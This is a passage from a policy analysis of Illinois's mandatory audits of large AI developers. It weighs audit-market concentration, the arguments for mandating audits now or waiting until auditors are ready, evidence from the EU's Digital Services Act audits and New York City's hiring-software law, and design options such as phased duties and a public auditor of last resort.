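A mandate could also leave a few firms in control of the audits, as has already happened at the top of the financial audit market. The Big Four accounting firms audit about 90 percent of the largest companies listed in the United States, but a much smaller share of smaller listed companies, according to Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026). In the EU, they receive over 86 percent of the revenue from audits of listed companies, banks and insurers, according to a European Commission analysis cited by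 ECMI, a research institute for capital markets.

The top of the British audit market is hard to enter. The Financial Reporting Council's *FRC report highlights non-Big Four firms continuing to build presence* (2025) shows that firms outside the Big Four increased their share of audits of "public interest entities", which include listed companies and banks, from 22 percent at the start of the decade to 40 percent in 2024. But ICAEW's *Non-Big Four firms grow PIE audit share* (2025) puts their share at only 13 percent for the 350 largest companies on the London market. The second figure is more relevant here because most developers that need an Illinois audit are very large companies.

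#### Price and quality

Most of the evidence on prices concerns competition for clients. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market*, an accounting study, found that existing auditors were less able to raise their fees when other firms were bidding for the client. There was less bidding in industries where a few auditors dominated. More bidding was also associated with better audits, as measured by how often companies later had to correct their accounts. The researchers had considered that competition might instead make audits worse, because auditors afraid of losing a client would go easy on its managers.

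Large audit firms don't necessarily do worse work. In 2025, American inspectors found too little evidence behind the opinion in 8 percent of the Big Four audits they examined, compared with 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton, two of the next-largest firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The Big Four's figure had been 26 percent two years earlier. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that breaking up a concentrated market wouldn't automatically improve audits.

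Auditors can also compete on price alone. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) warns that without a credible market, auditors who don't do the work properly will undercut those who do. The warning comes from an auditor, who has an interest in rules that favour established firms, but the old system in Gujarat had much the same problem.

#### Whether AI audits will go the same way

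A recent European mandate suggests that mandatory audits might favour large audit firms. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have yearly independent audits. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025). *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reports that EY alone audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. Nobody had done these audits before, and the platforms mostly turned to firms they already knew. The results were mixed, and *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), which examined the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines, found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

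The Big Four would find it harder to dominate the technical half of AI audits, because they don't employ most of the people who can test frontier models. Certification firms such as Schellman also want the work. But if the Big Four led the audits and hired METR or Apollo for the technical questions, a few firms would dominate both halves of the market.

With so few auditors, losing one would matter a lot. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, accounting's Big Five became four, and Andersen's clients had to find new auditors among those four and smaller firms.

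A shortage of auditors could also raise prices for organisations that the mandate doesn't cover. *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets* (Duguay et al., 2019) found that Sarbanes-Oxley increased demand from listed companies faster than the supply of auditors could grow. Fee increases for nonprofits more than doubled, and private companies cut their use of audited or reviewed accounts in bank loans by 12 percent. An exempt AI startup that wanted a voluntary audit for its hospital customers could face the same problem. The problem didn't last in the nonprofit market, where concentration had fallen by more than half within five years of the law, partly because auditors began to specialise in one type of client.

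### Trade groups and developers

NetChoice told Governor Pritzker that money spent on compliance is not spent on improving AI or making it safer. Its letter repeats Bos's argument about startups, but neither the letter nor her testimony includes an estimate of what an audit would cost or mentions that small independent companies are exempt. NetChoice's members include Google and Meta, which will almost certainly need audits, although it says its views are not necessarily theirs.

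Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, a lobby group for startups, objects to the Illinois law's audit requirement but considers the rest of the law defensible and close to California's. He also says that the major AI companies are essentially regulating themselves (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). The other critics in that article say the law is what the leading AI companies want and makes it harder for startups to enter the market.

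The audit duty falls on Google, Meta and SpaceX, which can pay $4 million as easily as OpenAI can, and not on a startup with $50 million in revenue. This doesn't fit very well with the critics' view that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a rule they can easily afford because it will burden their competitors. That view would be more plausible if the two companies were lobbying to lower the threshold, or if they expected later laws to lower it.

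Large developers may also endorse mandatory audits because they think the audits will make AI safer, or at least reassure customers and the public. They already publish safety frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so a compliance audit would add less to their costs than it would for a company starting from nothing. And they may prefer a modest law to a stricter one. An endorsement alone can't show which of these motives mattered most.

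The two companies' positions on a tougher proposal are more informative because they differ. A Massachusetts Senate bill would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks from their models. At AAL-1 prices, three evaluations a year would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, which is still trivial for either company. Anthropic has split from OpenAI and Google over the bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If both companies simply wanted rules that burden smaller rivals, they would have little reason to disagree.

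## Whether a mandate should wait for the profession or can create it

A developer that can easily afford an audit still has to find someone able to do it. Critics of the Illinois law think the state should have waited until enough people could do the work, while supporters expect the law to produce them. The EU and New York City provide some evidence of how auditors and their clients respond to a mandate, because both required audits that nobody was selling when legislators wrote the rules.

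### The two arguments

The argument for waiting is mostly Bos's, and goes roughly like this:

1. When the duty begins, developers will need more audits than qualified auditors can perform.
2. Many developers will then buy hollow audits, in which someone signs a report after examining very little.
3. Hollow audits do harm, because people trust a company that nobody has really checked.
4. Developers that can't find an auditor will face penalties for failing to do the impossible, which is unfair.
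5. Therefore, no duty should begin until auditors are ready.

Bos told the Illinois House that the audit requirement "becomes theater" if auditors have to check companies against undefined rules.

The argument for a mandate now has a similar structure:

1. Few people train for work that nobody has to buy.
2. If a law sets a date, firms will hire and train people in time for it.
3. The first audits will be imperfect, but they will improve with practice.
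4. A few years of imperfect audits are better than a few years of none.
5. Therefore, legislators should set a date.

NYU Stern relies mainly on the claim about dates.

All but two of these premises are empirical. The claim about unfairness is moral, though it matters only if compliance is impossible. The other exception is the claim that imperfect audits are better than none. Researchers could measure how many problems such audits catch and how much unearned trust they create, but legislators would still have to weigh one against the other.

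Existing firms could probably handle Illinois's compliance audits, about ten a year, so the predicted shortage looks doubtful there. The claim that few people train without a mandate is also too strong, since METR and Apollo Research both grew before any state required audits. But neither has performed a complete audit of a company, perhaps because no one has had to buy one.

The argument for waiting also assumes, though Bos doesn't say so, that auditors will become ready without a mandate. If they aren't ready because they lack customers, legislators and auditors could end up waiting for each other.

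Early signs suggest that setting a date makes companies prepare. The law firm Cooley advises developers to start well before 2028 on building governance that an auditor could check, because designing it can take a long time. Cooley sells this kind of advice, so its recommendation is only weak evidence that developers are following it.

### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first audit period began in August 2023, but the EU did not publish its detailed rules for auditors until February 2024. Even so, the services found auditors, and all 19 in the first group had published an audit report by the end of 2024.

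EY, Deloitte and KPMG did all but two of those audits, and many of the big firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*. Of the smaller firms, FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

Auditors give a separate opinion on each legal duty. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

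| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with an audit report | 19 | 23 |
| Positive opinions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative opinions | 11% | 6% |

The auditors were willing to criticize their clients. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, 43 percent of the reports contained a negative conclusion on how promptly and fully the service told users of its decisions on content they had reported.

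The rise in positive opinions is harder to interpret, because four services were new in the second round and the percentages leave out every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG, which performs DSA audits itself, also found that auditors didn't consistently explain how they had tested each duty.

#### What the auditors would not judge

Auditors had the most trouble with the DSA's most ambitious duties, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to areas such as public health and elections. The law sets no benchmark for how well a platform must do this. Most auditors checked whether the platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork was in order. They usually didn't check whether it had found the right risks, according to the DSA Observatory, a research group at the University of Amsterdam.

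For Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress, the auditors gave no opinion on most of these duties, because the European Commission was already investigating the companies. EY also declined to judge other provisions at Facebook, 14 in total. It reasoned that the Commission might have contrary evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong had recommended this approach. The DSA Observatory suspects that the firms were also afraid of liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

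As a result, the public got no independent opinion where it had the most reason to want one. In 2024, KPMG declined to say whether TikTok had properly assessed its systemic risks. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks of its main video feed, which can keep showing users similar videos about sadness or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

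Even where auditors did give opinions, they often avoided deciding what the law meant. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and the audit criteria in its Facebook report mostly repeat the text of the law. The law requires Facebook to handle complaints in a "timely" way, and EY used Meta's own definition of that, 72 hours. The DSA Observatory found no case in which EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate. But the reports did at least reveal these definitions, so outsiders could criticise them.

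Different auditors also handled the same duty very differently. One rule forbids platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that at Meta, EY accepted the age a user had typed in as enough for reasonable certainty. At YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of adults from minors "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure.

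KPMG was more candid about TikTok, saying it couldn't get enough evidence on all the changes to TikTok's recommendation systems to judge whether users' choices had worked throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms got positive ones on evidence that seemed no better. This gives auditors a reason not to disclose gaps in their evidence. But the study covered only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential versions may contain better evidence.

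A Commission official was much happier with the first round, calling it by and large a success and saying many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). Both views could be right, because an audit that mainly checks paperwork can still get a company to fix its complaint forms.

#### What changed in later rounds

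FTI Consulting showed that an auditor could be tougher. It judged X's handling of systemic risk despite the Commission's investigation, and was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties. For example, X had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI found that X had treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and thought X should also have considered whether it created risk.

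X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired a different auditor, BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating. Larkfield could do the same in Illinois.

The Commission has since clarified some of the criteria. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users for their age is not sufficient by itself. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that in the third round most companies compared their own practices with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that users would move to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The guidelines probably made this easier, though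 FTI had criticised X without them.

The DSA evidence therefore supports part of each argument. Firms appeared as soon as the law required audits, as supporters of a mandate would predict. But the firms were mostly accountants applying their usual methods, and the audits were often shallow, as Bos would predict. Experience alone did not fix this, and the clearest improvement came after the regulator explained what one of the duties meant.

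### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 had much less effect. The city postponed enforcement twice, until July 2023. Employers that use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote must now have an independent auditor check it for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent), according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

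These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because it covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two companies could use the same program to rank applicants and reach opposite answers about whether they need an audit. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing report means the employer broke the law or the law didn't apply. The study calls this "null compliance".

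Employers also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply. Suppose a program advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women. The ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid such a ratio, but publishing it could lead to a lawsuit under other laws. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results kept those results private or decided that the law didn't cover them.

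A shortage of auditors might explain some of the missing reports. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible explanations, and only one is that employers were still looking for an auditor in a new industry. The law's weak enforcement seems a more likely cause. The city agency acted on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. A maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day does little to deter employers if nobody looks for violations.

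In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors checked the agency's work by reviewing 32 companies. They found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the agency had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the agency handled complaints (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

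This is a problem for the argument that mandates create professions. A duty creates demand only if companies believe it applies to them and that someone will notice if they ignore it.

### What made an audit more than a formality

| | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which companies the law covers | The European Commission, publicly | Each employer, using vague tests | Each developer, using numerical tests |
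| Where the reports go | The public and the Commission | The employer's website | The public and two state bodies |
| What the auditor judges | Many duties, some very broad | Bias ratios | The Act's main duties, including the developer's own framework |
| Response to a bad report | The company must publish a reply, and the Commission can fine it | None under this law | The Attorney General can sue over the underlying violation |

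In the EU, a missing report is easy to notice. When KPMG compiled its second-round figures, it could name Temu and XNXX as the two newly covered services that had not published one. Illinois is closer to the EU than to New York City in this respect, because computing power and revenue are much easier to check than how much weight a manager gives to a program's ranking.

The more successful DSA audits usually also involved a narrow question or a detailed standard. Auditors could easily check whether a platform had kept the documents behind its risk assessment, but they found it very hard to judge whether the assessment was good. Most of the questions Illinois auditors would face are of the easier kind, if developers write precise frameworks.

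But a precise requirement doesn't guarantee a useful audit. Local Law 144 requires a ratio that anyone with the data can calculate, and that ratio does little to explain why the software rejected a particular applicant. In both places, the law mostly produced the kind of auditor its minimum requirements called for. A legislature that wants auditors who can test frontier models has to require some testing, because otherwise accounting firms will have no reason to hire people with that skill.

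### Whether to study readiness first

Bos's fallback, a readiness study, is a good idea. But if no duty could begin until the missing pieces were in place, as she proposed, developers could delay the duty by holding up the preparations. Larkfield could decline a trial audit, offer a fee that no competent firm would accept, or object to every draft standard, and the study would then correctly report that auditors weren't ready. Bos proposed no deadline and no conclusive test of readiness. The study would also have little to measure if nobody had performed a complete audit.

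Legislators could reverse the default by having the audit requirement take effect on a fixed date unless the study found too few auditors. In that case, the law would require shallower audits for a year or two instead of none. The study would have to include a few complete trial audits, and the people running it would have to announce their test of readiness before collecting evidence. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate, since refusing a trial audit would no longer postpone the requirement.

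### Ways to match the duty to the supply of auditors

The simplest way to match a mandate to the supply of auditors is to phase it in. If auditors can perform five thorough audits in 2028 and ten in 2029, a law could cover five developers in the first year and all ten in the second. The largest developers should probably go first, because they have the most capable models and can best cope with an inexperienced auditor's mistakes. The later deadlines may be postponed repeatedly, as they were for small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley. A law can make this less likely by requiring a new vote for each extension.

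Starting with lower assurance lets every developer begin at once, because each audit takes less work. Brundage and colleagues would start with AAL-1 and make AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. But readers may mistake a limited audit for a thorough one, and companies may lobby to keep the lower level permanently. The EU originally planned to move sustainability reports from limited to reasonable assurance, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the second step. Setting a firm date for the higher level, and clearly labeling every report with its assurance level until then, would help with both problems.

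An exception for developers that can't find a qualified auditor would address Bos's complaint about impossible duties. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar exception for outside evaluators. To stop Larkfield from making an offer designed to fail, a law could require it to publish the fee, timetable and access it offered, and let the firms that declined explain why. The law could also make Larkfield pay what it had saved on the audit into a fund for training auditors, so that it would never save money by failing to find one.

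With provisional accreditation, developers would know which firms they can safely hire before anyone has written a full set of qualifications. A state could approve a firm for two years based on its staff and past work, then have experts re-check one of its audits before renewing the approval. But firms would advertise the approval as a seal of quality from the first day, and officials might renew it automatically to avoid a shortage of auditors. If approval expired without a re-check, officials would at least have to get one done.

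A public auditor of last resort would guarantee that every developer could find an auditor. American states make similar arrangements for drivers no insurer will accept, usually at a higher price. A state office with four or five staff could hire specialists for the occasional audit nobody else would do. It should charge more than private firms. If it charged less, developers would go to it first, and private auditors would lose the work they need to grow. It would also need some protection from politicians who wanted a particular company to pass or fail.

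All these designs work better if legislators know how many audits are possible. Brundage and colleagues want public assessments, paid for by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers, and these could show whether a shortage was real and whether it was shrinking. However, auditors hoping for business might exaggerate their capacity, and developers hoping for a delay might encourage low estimates. Counting named specialists' free hours would be more reliable than asking each firm how many audits it could do, because several firms may be relying on the same person.

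If a year's count showed enough people for only five thorough audits, the state could choose five of the ten developers at random for those and require limited audits of the rest. No developer would know in advance which kind it would get, so all ten would have to keep records good enough for a thorough one.

### What Illinois can do before 2028

Illinois has already chosen a fixed date, nearly 18 months after the governor signed the law. That is longer than the EU gave its first DSA auditors to prepare under detailed rules. Illinois still has most of this time left but no schedule for using it.

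Several of the developers will have some practice with independent audits under the DSA. Google, Meta and X, which SpaceX now owns, have had them since the first round. OpenAI will join them, because the Commission placed ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest category on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties, including independent audits, apply to ChatGPT's search function. DSA audits don't cover catastrophic risk as Illinois defines it, but companies learn from them to keep records that outsiders can check. Accounting firms could also carry weaker habits from DSA audits into their work in Illinois.

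The state's emergency management agency could discourage those habits through the non-binding guidance that NYU Stern suggests. It could publish the guidance in 2027 and ask for the following:

- **Interpretations.** Auditors should say how they understood vague terms such as "material", and whether they or the developer chose the meaning.
- **Investigations.** Auditors should not skip a requirement just because the Attorney General is investigating it. If they lack evidence, they should say what is missing.
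- **Withheld material.** Auditors should describe the kinds of documents they could not see. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in audits, so some may refuse to hand over documents that their lawyers wrote.
- **Replies.** Developers should answer each of the auditor's recommendations in public, as the DSA requires.
- **Changes of auditor.** A developer that replaces its auditor should explain why, and the old auditor should be free to respond.

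The agency could also post all the audit reports on one web page, next to the list of developers that have filed disclosure statements. It will receive the redacted reports anyway, and readers could easily see which developers had no report. New York City has no central collection of its audit reports.

Guidance could recommend limited assurance for audits in 2028 and reasonable assurance from 2030. This wouldn't conflict with the Act, but an auditor would still have to look closely enough to write the detailed assessment of internal controls. The agency could also suggest different reporting months for different developers and invite two or three of them to try a voluntary audit in 2027.

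Guidance can't excuse a developer from the audit or make Larkfield's auditor follow this advice. The Attorney General could ease the first problem by announcing what counts as an honest search for an auditor, for example offering a reasonable fee, giving several months' notice and keeping a record of who declined. That would give developers much of the protection of an exception without amending the law, though a later Attorney General could withdraw the announcement.

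The legislature would have to create a public auditor, an approval scheme or a right to inspect auditors' working papers. To help legislators decide, in 2028 the agency could ask each developer how many firms bid for its audit, what they charged and how many hours the technical specialists worked, and put the answers in its first report. If every developer had at least two serious bids, Illinois wouldn't need an auditor of last resort. If several had none, legislators could decide whether to create one before the next round of audits.
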